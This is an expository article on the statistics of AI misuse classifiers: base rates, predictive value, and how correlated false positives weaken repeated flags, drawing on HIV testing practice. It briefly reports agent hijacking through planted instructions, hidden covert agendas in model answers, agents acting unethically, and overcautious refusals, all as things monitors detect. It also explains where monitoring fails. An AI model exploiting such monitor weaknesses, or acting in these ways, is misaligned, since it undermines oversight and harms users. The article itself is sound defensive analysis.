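# Repeated flags from correlated misuse classifiers: when does a second positive raise predictive value?

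## Why most flags are false when harmful requests are rare

A misuse classifier is a program that reads a request to an AI system, or the exchange that follows, and classifies it as harmful or harmless. A positive result, meaning harmful, is called a flag. Companies that offer chatbots and AI agents run these classifiers on their traffic to block dangerous answers and to find accounts whose users repeatedly ask for help with things like weapons or computer break-ins. Most classifiers are machine-learning models, and some are general-purpose language models prompted to do this classification.

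Harmful requests are a very small share of the traffic, so a misuse classifier can be right about nearly every request and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags. Screening for rare diseases has the same problem, and the usual remedy is a second test. A second classifier helps in the same way if it goes wrong on different benign requests from the first. But classifiers that share training data, labels or an underlying model are likely to go wrong on the same requests, in which case the second flag may add very little, however accurate each classifier is by itself.

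### One flag in a million requests

Prevalence is the share of requests that are harmful. Sensitivity is the probability that the classifier flags a harmful request, and the false positive rate is the probability that it flags a benign one. Medical writers more often give the specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. A reviewer looking at a flag needs the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the probability that a flagged request is truly harmful. Machine-learning papers call PPV "precision" and sensitivity "recall".

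Suppose 1,000,000 requests arrive and 10 of them are harmful. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 9 of the harmful requests and about 1,000 of the 999,990 benign ones. Only 9 of these 1,009 flags are correct, so the PPV is about 0.9%, or one in 112, even though the classifier classifies 99.9% of requests correctly. Only one harmful request remains among the 999,000 or so that were not flagged, so the probability that an unflagged request is harmful falls from ten in a million to about one in a million.

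These figures are illustrative. The prevalence is assumed and the sensitivity is generous, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has calibrated classifiers to this false positive rate in practice. According to *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a study of safety and hallucination detectors, deployed classifiers often need false positive rates below 1%. At exactly 1%, one fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe items, and only 13.8% when the model reasoned in writing before its verdict. In the example, the 40% classifier would correctly flag 4 harmful requests and falsely flag about 10,000 harmless ones, a PPV of 0.04%.

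Bayes' rule gives the same answers without a head count. With *p* for prevalence, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate,

PPV = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The rule is easier to use in odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × *s*/*f*.

The factor *s*/*f* is the likelihood ratio of a flag, here 0.9/0.001 = 900. The odds before the flag are about 1 to 100,000, and multiplying by 900 gives about 1 to 111, or the same 0.9% as before. A ratio of 900 is extremely strong by medical standards. A clinical scale reproduced in *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (Balayla, 2024) rates a test with a ratio of 100 as a "very strong confirmer". The classifier in the example is excellent, but most of its flags are still false because harmful requests are so rare.

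*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) rearranges the PPV formula to give the smallest likelihood ratio that reaches a target PPV. For a PPV of 50%, the ratio must equal the odds against harm. The paper studies tools that American courts use to predict violent re-arrest before trial. At a 3% base rate, such a tool needs a ratio of about 32 for half of its positive predictions to be correct, but current tools have ratios of roughly 2 to 6, according to published evidence. In the million-request example, the required ratio is about 100,000. At a sensitivity of 0.9, the classifier would need a false positive rate of nine in a million, which is over a hundred times lower than 0.1%.

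Pollanen also proves that recalibration, which rescales the scores so that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, cannot close such a gap. A rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same items above each corresponding cut-off, so the likelihood ratio does not change. A stricter cut-off can raise the ratio, but it also misses more harmful requests.

Computer security faced the same problem a generation ago. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small installation that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Two in every 100,000 records therefore belong to an intrusion. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 2% of alarms are true,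 and Axelsson writes that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He had no experiments on security staff to support that last point, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before it is wrong half the time.

### How rare harmful requests are

The results so far depend on the assumed prevalence of ten harmful requests per million. The table varies that prevalence and keeps the example's classifier the same.

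| Prevalence | True flags per million requests | False flags per million requests | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.05% | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 8% | 72,000 | 920 | 98.7% |

With a classifier this good, most flags are false only when fewer than about 1 request in 900 is harmful. Whether most flags are false in practice therefore depends on how common harmful requests are in real traffic, and there is little public evidence on this.

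The clearest published rates concern users in distress rather than misuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thinking. Among users active in a given week, the estimates are 0.07% and 0.15%. These rates are several times higher than the rates per message, so a prevalence figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts messages, conversations or people. OpenAI also compares these cases to rare diseases and accepts some false positives to achieve useful recall. It warns that at such low rates, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

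*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe form, a potential to distort the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. This harm is also rare, but it is a harm to the user.

The closest figure to a misuse rate comes from an accidental gap in classifier coverage. Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the traffic of about 50,000 outside contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to the company's August 2026 risk report, as covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic later had a Claude model search every human turn in those 133 million exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high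 risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming (staged attacks that test the safeguards). Staff read the 62 and found a handful of conversations with possible dual use but no clearly concerning misuse.

Sixty-two transcripts in 133 million exchanges is about one in two million, and staff judged none of the 62 to be a clear case. That is consistent with a very low prevalence but doesn't measure it, because contractors doing paid work don't represent the public and nobody knows how many harmful transcripts the search missed. The episode also shows that the number of false alarms depends heavily on how "harmful" is defined. A red-teamer's request may have exactly the content that the classifier is meant to catch, but a reviewer looking for real attackers will still count it as a false alarm.

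At the other end, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of AI agents, takes a figure of roughly 8% from two earlier datasets of real chatbot conversations. One of them was collected to study toxicity, a far broader category than help with weapons. No developer appears to have published how common the narrow, severe kinds of misuse are in ordinary public traffic. The running example's rate of ten in a million is therefore a plausible guess for a severe category but would be badly wrong for a broad one.

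### Measured detectors at low prevalence

Several groups have recently replaced illustrative error rates with measured ones for detectors built on language models or aimed at them. Each group measured errors on a test set with many positives, then used Bayes' rule to calculate precision at a lower prevalence. They calculated the drop in precision rather than observing it, so the figures hold only if the error rates stay the same in live traffic.

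Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested whether language models acting as judges can spot hidden intentions, or covert agendas such as undisclosed advertising, in another model's answers. They wrote workflows that made two small models produce such answers on cue, and collected responses to 4,000 prompts across ten categories, half with the hidden intention and half without. Some judges received a description of the category to look for. In that easier setting, GPT-4.1 detected excessive caution that blocks legitimate questions with a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.99, which implies a false positive rate of about 22%. With the same error rates, precision would fall to about 19% at a prevalence of 5% and about 4% at a prevalence of 1%.

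Without a description of the category, the judges made opposite kinds of errors. Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% of hidden intentions but flagged 66% of clean answers, while OpenAI's o3 flagged only 3% of clean answers but missed 52% of hidden intentions. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5 for Opus 4 and 16 for o3, so a flag from o3 is much stronger evidence. Even so, at a prevalence of 1%, only about 14% of o3's flags would be true. The more recent GPT-5.4 had a false positive rate of 10%, compared with 19% for GPT-4.1, but missed somewhat more hidden intentions. Its likelihood ratio is about 7, compared with about 4 for GPT-4.1, but if the odds are a thousand to one against a hidden intention, fewer than 1% of either model's flags would be true.

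Detectors of hijacked agents can also produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. An attacker can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, and a detector looks for traces of this in the agent's actions. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied the share. In their own experiments, a simple statistical detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless session 88% of the time. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 0.076, with 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1% its precision would be 0.004.

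The false positive rate, which the textbook formula treats as one fixed number, is an average over benign requests that differ a good deal in how easily they trigger a classifier. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that look suspicious. Its precision at a 2% attack rate ranged from 0.117 to 0.039, depending on the mix of the two. When the language-model monitor AlignmentCheck ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, its implied precision at that attack rate varied even more, from 0.054 on one benchmark to 0.320 on another.

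Prevalence does not change how detectors rank by positive predictive value (PPV), because the likelihood ratio determines the order. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models as checkers of invented citations, finds that the ranking stays essentially the same as the share of invented citations moves between 1% and 5%. But even the best independent checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reaches a PPV of only about 16% at a realistic share of 2%.

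*PreAct-Bench* is a partial exception to the general collapse in precision. It contains 1,000 written sequences of actions by an AI agent in five areas, from academic admissions to cybersecurity. A monitor is given only the innocuous early steps and must predict whether the agent will later act unethically. At a prevalence of 8%, Google's Gemma3-27B had a precision of 34.9%, while GPT-5.4 reached 100% but missed 31% of the bad sequences. None of the seven monitors compared had both a precision of at least 70% and a miss rate of at most 25%.

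GPT-5.4's perfect precision means that the monitor raised no false alarms on the benchmark, but this precision may not hold for rarer harms. A monitor with a true false positive rate of 0.1% would raise no false alarms on 1,000 benign sequences more than a third of the time. Yet if only ten cases in a million were harmful, its PPV would be below 1%. Test sets of this size therefore cannot distinguish a highly accurate monitor from one whose flags would nearly all be false when harm is that rare.

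### The prevalence threshold

In the table above, PPV barely moves as prevalence falls from 8% to 1%, and then it drops away. Balayla (2020), in *Prevalence Threshold (ϕe) and the Geometry of Screening Curves*, gave the bend in this curve a name and a formula. The slope of PPV against prevalence is

*sf* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))².

For the example classifier the slope is 900 when prevalence is close to zero and 1/900 when it is close to one. Somewhere between, it equals 1. That happens where *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = √(*sf*), and solving for *p* gives the prevalence threshold:

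*p* = √*f* / (√*s* + √*f*) = 1 / (1 + √(likelihood ratio)).

The square root of 900 is 30, so the threshold is 1/31, or 3.2%. At that prevalence, the PPV is 30/31, or 96.8%, and a flag raises the odds of harm from 1:30 to 30:1.

The point of slope 1 is also where the PPV curve bends most sharply, because the curve is part of a hyperbola with one horizontal and one vertical asymptote, and such a hyperbola turns fastest where it runs at 45 degrees. For any classifier better than chance, the curve bends the same way throughout, as the body of Balayla's 2020 paper correctly states. It therefore has no inflection point, which is where a curve switches from bending one way to bending the other. However, Balayla calls the point of slope 1 an inflection point in the 2020 paper's conclusion and again in 2024.

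Flags can still be reliable when prevalence is below the threshold. Balayla's example is a nasal swab test for COVID-19 with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, which gives a threshold of 9.3%. Because active infections were rarer than that, Balayla concludes that a significant proportion of positive results were false. That may have been true at the time, but it does not follow from prevalence being below the threshold. Just under 9.3%, the test's PPV is still about 90%, and it falls to one half only when prevalence is near 1%. The gap is proportionally wider for the misuse classifier, which has a threshold of 3.2% and a PPV of one half at a prevalence of 0.11%.

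The threshold formula can't determine whether to act on a flag, because it doesn't include the harm done by each kind of mistake. Acting makes sense when the odds that a request is harmful exceed the harm of acting against a benign request divided by the harm of letting a harmful one through. If letting one through is a thousand times worse than refusing a benign request, a probability just under 0.1% is enough, so a flag with a PPV of 0.9% justifies a refusal. If the action is closing an account, and closing an innocent person's account is as bad as leaving a misuser's open, the probability has to exceed 50%. For detention before trial, Pollanen uses 50% only as an analogy with the civil standard of proof, and points out that American legal doctrine has no agreed probability of future crime that justifies detention.

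The 3.2% threshold is a prevalence, a point on the horizontal axis of the curve, not a minimum PPV that a classifier must reach for its flags to be useful. Once a classifier has flagged a request, its PPV of 0.9% becomes the starting probability for the next test. That is below the threshold for a second classifier with a likelihood ratio of 900, so the second classifier would start on the steep part of its curve, where a flag changes the probability of harm most. But it would need to have that ratio among the 1,009 requests that the first classifier has already flagged, and a ratio measured on ordinary traffic does not guarantee that.

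## How repeated positives raise predictive value when errors are independent

Suppose the second classifier keeps its likelihood ratio of 900 on the 1,009 requests that the first one flagged. Nine of them are harmful, and with a sensitivity of 0.9 the second classifier flags about eight. The other 1,000 are benign, and with a false positive rate of 0.1% it flags one. The PPV rises from 0.9% to 89%.

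*Bayesian updating and sequential testing* (Balayla, 2022) does the same calculation for any number of positive medical tests. The algebra is correct except for one limit, but it applies only to tests whose errors are independent in a specific sense, and two classifiers can easily fail to meet that condition.

### The odds after several flags

One flag multiplies the odds of harm by the likelihood ratio *s*/*f*. The result becomes the starting odds for the second flag, and if that flag is as strong as the first, it multiplies them by *s*/*f* again. So

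odds after *n* flags = odds before any flag × (*s*/*f*)ⁿ,

or, as a probability,

PPV after *n* flags = *ps*ⁿ / (*ps*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)*f*ⁿ).

Balayla treats the whole run of tests as one result and applies Bayes' rule once. If the tests are independent, a person with the disease tests positive *n* times in a row with probability *s*ⁿ, and a person without it does so with probability *f*ⁿ.

In the million-request example, the odds start at 1 to 99,999. One flag raises them to about 1 to 111, two flags to 8.1 to 1, and three flags to 7,290 to 1, which is a PPV of 99.99%.

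Balayla also turns the formula round to find how many positives a target PPV requires. With *t* for the target, taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln[*t*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *t*))] / ln(*s*/*f*), rounded up to a whole number.

For a target of 95% in the example, the numerator is ln(19 × 99,999), or 14.46, and the denominator is ln 900, or 6.80. The quotient is 2.13, so reaching the target takes three flags. No finite number of flags reaches 100% unless every request was harmful to begin with.

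Because the formula contains the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, weaker classifiers need fewer flags than one might expect. Before rounding, a classifier with a ratio of 30, the square root of 900, needs only twice as many flags as one with a ratio of 900. This comes to 4.25, which rounds up to five.

The flags can come from different classifiers. Balayla (2020), in *Derivation of Generalized Equations for the Predictive Value of Sequential Screening Tests*, replaces the power with the product of the tests' individual likelihood ratios. If the second classifier in the example had a ratio of 40 instead of 900, two flags would give a PPV of about 26%.

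As the number of positives grows without limit, the PPV tends to 1 if the sensitivity exceeds the false positive rate, stays at the prevalence if the two are equal, and tends to 0 if the sensitivity is lower. This is because the PPV's limit depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Balayla's 2022 paper gives the same three outcomes but mistakenly compares the sensitivity with 0.5. That cut-off is right for a test whose false positive rate is 0.5, or whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, but not in general.

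The fine-tuned safety classifier in *Reasoning's Razor* caught 40.0% of unsafe items at a false positive rate of 1%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 40. Four independent flags from such a classifier would raise a prevalence of ten in a million to a PPV of 96%. This is a counterexample to Balayla's stated limit, which implies that more flags should push the PPV towards zero.

Later in the same paper he finds the correct boundary. His formula gives a negative number of tests when sensitivity and specificity add up to less than 1, which means the sensitivity is below the false positive rate. He proposes rounding up to make the formula usable, but that doesn't help here, because a positive result is then evidence against the disease and no run of positives can raise the PPV above the prevalence.

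### When several flags cross the prevalence threshold

The prevalence threshold, 3.2% for the example classifier, marks the bend in the curve of PPV against prevalence. A simple rule gives the number of flags that carry a request past it. Write *L* for the likelihood ratio. The threshold is 1 / (1 + √*L*), which in odds is 1/√*L*. After *k* flags the odds of harm are the prior odds times *L*ᵏ, so *k* flags reach the threshold when

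prior odds × *L*ᵏ ≥ 1/√*L*.

Dividing both sides by *L*ᵏ, the prior odds must be at least *L* to the power −(*k* + ½).

For a ratio of 900, one flag is enough if the prior odds are at least 1 to 27,000, and two are enough if they are at least 1 to 24.3 million. The prior odds of 1 to 99,999 in the example lie between these figures, so the example needs two flags.

At the threshold, where the prior odds are exactly 1 to 27,000, one flag raises the probability of harm to only 3.2%, so 30 of every 31 flags are still false. A second flag raises the PPV to at least 96.8%.

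Balayla (2020), in *On the Formalism of The Screening Paradox*, aims for that higher figure. He is concerned that successful screening and treatment make a disease rarer and so lower the test's PPV, and he calculates how many positives would restore it to its value at the threshold. He describes the result as the number needed to surpass the prevalence threshold, but it is always one more than that, because the odds have to reach √*L* instead of 1/√*L*, which takes one more factor of *L*. In the example, reaching his target takes three flags.

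### The premises

The multiplication rests on four premises:

1. Sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same at every repeat.
2. Among benign requests, the verdicts are independent of one another.
3. Among harmful requests, the verdicts are independent of one another.
4. Every test is positive.

If all four hold, the conclusion follows by arithmetic.

The product formula allows each classifier its own error rates, so assuming constant rates is partly a convenience. But the rates must be the true ones for the traffic being classified. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that operators assume future inputs will resemble the calibration data. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, the drop goes unnoticed until someone supplies correct labels, and periodic checks may take days or weeks to find it.

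Repeated flags compound an error in the likelihood ratio. Suppose the false positive rate of both classifiers has risen unnoticed from 0.1% to 0.3%. Each flag then has a likelihood ratio of 300 instead of the assumed 900. After two flags, the odds are a ninth of what the formula gives, and the PPV is 47% instead of 89%.

The PPV after two flags depends far more on the independence premise for benign requests than on the one for harmful requests. The figure of 89% assumes that the second classifier flags one of the 1,000 benign requests that the first flagged, but it could flag anywhere from none to all of them. The number of harmful requests flagged twice varies much less, because if each classifier catches nine of the ten, either eight or nine get both flags. So if only one benign request gets both flags, the PPV stays between 88.9% and 90%, however strongly the verdicts on harmful requests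 depend on each other. It rises slightly if the classifiers tend to miss the same harmful requests, because more of the others get both flags.

### Conditional independence

Two classifiers are conditionally independent when both of these equations hold:

P(both flag | benign) = *f*₁ × *f*₂

P(both flag | harmful) = *s*₁ × *s*₂

The vertical bar means "given that the request is". The conditional false positive rate is the probability that the second classifier flags a benign request that the first has already flagged. The first equation means that, under conditional independence, this rate equals the second classifier's ordinary false positive rate.

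Three or more classifiers may not be independent as a group even if every pair is. For example, three classifiers might each have a false positive rate of 0.1%, and each pair might flag the same benign request one time in a million, as independence requires. But all three pairs could be flagging the same requests, in which case requiring a third flag would remove none of the false positives that remained after two.

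Unconditional independence is different from conditional independence, and two useful classifiers never have it. In the running example, the second classifier flags 0.1% of all traffic but 0.9% of the traffic the first classifier flagged, and this difference comes entirely from harmful requests that both correctly flag. Balayla defines "orthogonal testing" as the serial use of statistically independent tests. Taken literally, this definition would exclude any two tests that both detect the disease, but Balayla's equations use conditional independence, which is the property that matters here.

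Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. Two good classifiers agree on nearly everything because both are nearly always right. If each has a false positive rate of 0.1%, they agree on 99.8% of benign requests when they share no false alarms and on 100% when they share all of them.

Using classifiers from different vendors doesn't guarantee conditional independence, since two companies can train on the same public data or start from the same base model. Running the classifiers at different times doesn't guarantee it either, unless whatever caused the first error has changed by the second run.

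Balayla warns that repeating a test under the same conditions, within a short time and perhaps with the same person reading it, "may not constitute a true independent observation". He advises using a different test after a first positive if one is available. This is sensible because a different test is more likely to make different errors, though it isn't guaranteed to. Three common ways of getting a second verdict on a request show what can go wrong.

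A deterministic classifier always returns the same verdict on the same text, so a second run flags all 1,009 requests again. The second run's false positive rate among requests already flagged is 100%, the second flag has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the PPV stays at 0.9%. Waiting a week between runs makes no difference if the text and the classifier are the same.

A language model used as a judge may give different verdicts on the same text because its output involves a random draw. Two draws are independent for any given text, but the formula requires independence across all benign texts. That condition fails because the judge is much more likely to flag some benign texts than others.

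Let *q* be the judge's probability of flagging a given benign request. The false positive rate *f* is the average of *q*. The probability of two flags is the average of *q*², which equals *f*² plus the variance of *q*, so the two draws are conditionally independent only if *q* is the same for every benign request. Suppose the judge flags 0.2% of benign requests half the time and never flags the rest. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, as in the example, but its conditional false positive rate is 50%.

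A human reviewer has knowledge that the classifier lacks and may well make different mistakes. But a reviewer who knows that the classifier flagged an item may defer to the classifier, or may dismiss the flag after seeing many false alarms. In both cases the second verdict depends partly on the first, even among equally harmless requests. Hiding the flag and mixing in items that the classifier passed removes this influence, but the reviewer and the classifier can still make the same mistake on benign requests that look dangerous to both.

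A reviewer who knows about the flag may also make fewer false positives. Seeing which phrase triggered the classifier may help them recognise a typical false alarm and dismiss it, which would push the conditional false positive rate below their ordinary one. Departures from independence can therefore raise or lower the PPV, so evaluators have to measure the direction of the effect.

### What the rule costs in missed harm

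The last premise, that every test is positive, describes an all-must-flag rule, under which the operator acts only if every classifier flags the request. Under an any-flag rule, one flag is enough. Böttcher and Felder, in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the formulas for both. Under the all-must-flag rule, the sensitivities multiply, and so do the false positive rates. Under the any-flag rule, the miss rates multiply, and so do the specificities.

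The table applies these formulas to the million requests, ten of them harmful, with classifiers like the one in the example.

| Rule | Classifiers | Harmful requests caught | Benign requests flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule | 1 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| All must flag | 2 | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
| All must flag | 3 | 7.3 | 0.001 | 99.99% |
| Any flag | 2 | 9.9 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| Any flag | 3 | 9.99 | 3,000 | 0.3% |

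Under the all-must-flag rule, sensitivity falls from 0.9 with one classifier to 0.81 with two and 0.73 with three, so the number of harmful requests missed rises from 1 to 1.9 and then 2.7. Missing more harmful requests may be a fair tradeoff when closing accounts on good evidence, but it is a poor one when blocking instructions for a weapon. The any-flag rule misses almost nothing in that case, but it refuses two or three times as many harmless requests as a single classifier.

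Requiring repeated flags misses many more harmful requests when the classifier has low sensitivity. In the example, the classifier that catches 40% of unsafe items needs four independent flags to raise PPV above 95%. Only 2.6% of harmful requests would be flagged all four times, so nearly all the misuse would get through despite the high PPV.

Böttcher and Felder assume conditional independence throughout. They defend this as common practice that simplifies the mathematics, and note that manufacturers usually report how each test performs alone, not how it depends on others. They accept that results may be correlated in practice. Under their assumption, the order of the tests affects only the cost. With the all-must-flag rule, the second classifier examines only the 1,009 requests the first one flagged, so it makes sense to start with a cheap classifier that flags few requests.

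Negative verdicts are also evidence, so ignoring them inflates the PPV. For the example classifier, a negative verdict multiplies the odds of harm by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), or about 0.1. Two positives and one negative therefore give a 45% probability of harm, compared with 89% for two positives alone. If an operator ran ten such classifiers and acted whenever at least two flagged a request, it would act on about 45 benign requests in the million and all ten harmful ones, for a PPV of 18%.

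The formula doesn't require people who test negative to go on to further tests, although Balayla writes that the results hold only if they do. Under conditional independence, stopping at the first negative doesn't change the PPV for people who test positive every time. The error comes from leaving out negative results that did occur.

### Three tests for HIV

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses an all-must-flag rule to diagnose HIV. Under its *Consolidated guidelines on differentiated HIV testing services* (2024), a person is diagnosed only after three positive tests in a row, each with a different product. A negative first test ends the process. The aim is a PPV of at least 99%, because a false diagnosis can commit someone to a lifetime of unnecessary treatment.

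WHO asks for a sensitivity of at least 99% from every test, and a specificity of at least 98% from the first test and 99% from the other two. At those minimums, the likelihood ratios are 49.5, 99 and 99. If 1% of the people tested have HIV, the product formula gives a PPV of 33% after one positive, 98% after two and 99.98% after three.

WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) reports modelled PPVs of 95.4% for a two-test strategy and 99.9% for a three-test strategy at the same 1% prevalence. The two-test figure is lower than simple multiplication suggests because the modelled strategy also retests people with conflicting results, which gives uninfected people more chances to be misdiagnosed. Before 2019, WHO recommended two tests wherever HIV prevalence was above 5%. But as more people with HIV learned their status, a smaller share of those still coming for tests were infected, and two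 positives no longer gave a PPV of 99%.

Per 100,000 people tested at 1% positivity, the third test cuts false diagnoses from about 47 to 1 and raises missed infections from 10 to 12. It increases total spending by less than half a percent, because most people need only the first test. This favorable trade-off depends on tests that miss very few infections, whereas misuse classifiers with a sensitivity of 0.9 or 0.4 miss a much larger share of true cases.

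WHO also rejects using the third test as a tiebreaker when the first two disagree. In one study it cites, tiebreakers accounted for 123 of 129 false positives.

The guidelines call for three products that "share minimal common false reactivity" rather than assuming that errors are independent. Such products seldom give false positives on the same blood samples. Infections such as dengue and sleeping sickness can cause false positives, as can antibodies from an experimental vaccine. These causes are in the person's blood, so repeating the same test on it is likely to repeat the error.

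WHO's instructions for conflicting results follow the same logic. If the first test is positive and the second negative, the tester repeats the first. If the repeat is negative, the tester reports a negative result, since the original positive may have been a mistake. A positive repeat never counts towards a diagnosis. The result is inconclusive, and the person returns in 14 days. WHO separately wants a different health worker to retest everyone before treatment begins, to catch mislabelled samples and misread results, and says that this doesn't replace the three tests.

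The earlier guidelines were based on models in which tests shared no false positives. Kosack, Shanks and colleagues (2017) checked this assumption in *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines* by running eight rapid tests on 2,780 blood samples from six sites in sub-Saharan Africa. Two technicians read each test without knowing each other's reading or the sample's true status.

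Of the 1,474 samples without HIV, a test called Determine gave false positives on 124 and one called Vikia on 61. If their errors had been independent, about five samples would have tested positive on both, but 46 did. Vikia's false positive rate was 4% overall but 37% on the samples Determine had wrongly flagged, so a second positive from Vikia was only about a ninth as strong as its overall rate implied. The two tests were different products from different manufacturers. Kosack and colleagues warn that companies increasingly rebrand or relabel one another's tests, so products with different names can contain the same antigens, the viral proteins that antibodies bind to.

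In Conakry, Guinea, two positives from Determine and Vikia gave a PPV of only 98.3%, even though each test had an estimated specificity of at least 99%. Requiring three positives brought the PPV of most combinations at the six sites to 99% or more, but 8% to 37% of the people tested there had HIV, which makes a high PPV easier to reach than it would be at 1%. The researchers also deliberately included every sample with an inconclusive result on site, which probably raised the number of false positives and may have exaggerated the overlap between tests.

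WHO recommends that each country run candidate tests on a panel of HIV-negative samples before choosing a combination. *Heterogeneity of false reactivity profiles of HIV assays* (Accrombessi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) pooled these studies from 14 countries. In nine countries, at least one pair of tests gave a false positive on the same sample. The affected pairs varied by country, and three pairs that shared false positives in Mali shared none in Zambia. Error rates for individual tests also varied, with one product giving false positives on 0.5% of samples in one country and 7.5% in another.

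These panels are too small to show that two tests' errors are independent, even if no sample gives a false positive on both. In *Verification of False Reactivity in HIV Rapid Diagnostic Tests*, Awoh, Takou and colleagues (2026) ran eight tests on 100 negative samples in Cameroon and found one sample that gave a false positive on two of them. That is enough reason to avoid pairing those two tests. But suppose one test gives false positives on two samples out of 230, the median panel size in the pooled studies, and a second test gets both of them right. The second test's false positive rate on samples the first test gets wrong could still be as high as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level. Such a panel can reveal a badly matched pair, but it can't confirm that two tests with 1% error rates fail together only once in 10,000 samples, the rate obtained by multiplying their error rates.

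## How correlated false positives limit what a second flag adds

If two classifiers tend to flag the same benign requests, multiplying their false positive rates understates how often both are wrong. The correct formula adds a term proportional to the correlation between their errors. When each classifier wrongly flags one benign request in a thousand, this term is larger than the product at any correlation above about 0.001.

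### The rate of shared false positives

Phi (φ) is the correlation between two classifiers' scores on benign requests, where a request scores 1 if the classifier flags it and 0 if it doesn't. Phi is 0 if their false positives are independent and 1 if they flag exactly the same benign requests.

The covariance of the two scores is P(both flag | benign) − *f*₁*f*₂, and φ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)) and √(*f*₂(1 − *f*₂)). Rearranging gives

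P(both flag | benign) = *f*₁*f*₂ + φ√(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)*f*₂(1 − *f*₂)).

If both classifiers have the same false positive rate *f*, this becomes *f*² + φ*f*(1 − *f*). Dividing by *f* gives the second classifier's conditional false positive rate:

*f* + φ(1 − *f*), or about *f* + φ when *f* is small.

When false positives are rare, φ is roughly the share of one classifier's false positives that the other also flags, minus the small share it would flag by chance.

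Medical statisticians have used this correction for decades. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) credits it to a 1985 paper by Vacek and uses separate covariances for people with and without the disease. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) derives the same formula for two language models that accept the same false claim. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies it to two safeguards that miss the same attack, and notes that it holds only if both receive the same input.

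φ can reach 0.50, the value calculated from the overlap between the false positives of the HIV tests Determine and Vikia.

### Two flags at different correlations

The table uses the same million requests, ten of them harmful, and the same two classifiers, each with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Only φ among benign requests varies. Verdicts on harmful requests stay independent, so on average 8.1 of the ten receive both flags.

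| φ | Conditional false positive rate | Likelihood ratio of the second flag | Benign requests flagged twice | PPV after two flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 900 | 1 | 89% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 450 | 2 | 80% |
| 0.007 | 0.8% | 113 | 8 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 82 | 11 | 42% |
| 0.05 | 5.1% | 18 | 51 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 10.1% | 8.9 | 101 | 7.4% |
| 0.3 | 30.1% | 3.0 | 301 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

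PPV falls to 50% at a φ of only about 0.007, where the classifiers share 8 of their 1,000 false positives instead of the one expected under independence. Two classifiers could share just 1% of their false positives, and most of the requests they both flag would still be benign.

*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.33 among six language-model reviewers on benign items. That figure may not apply to a strict classifier, because those reviewers raised false alarms far more often than once in a thousand items, but 0.33 is nearly fifty times the correlation that brings PPV down to 50%.

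The tolerable correlation between false positives depends on prevalence. PPV after two flags is 50% when the conditional false positive rate equals the number of harmful requests flagged twice divided by the number of benign requests flagged once. In the example this is 8.1/1,000, or 0.81%. Subtracting the 0.1% expected by chance gives a φ of about 0.007, above which PPV falls below 50%. This limit rises to 0.08 with 100 harmful requests per million instead of ten, and to 0.81 with 1,000. Correlated false positives are therefore most damaging for the rarest kinds of misuse, where a single flag is also least reliable.

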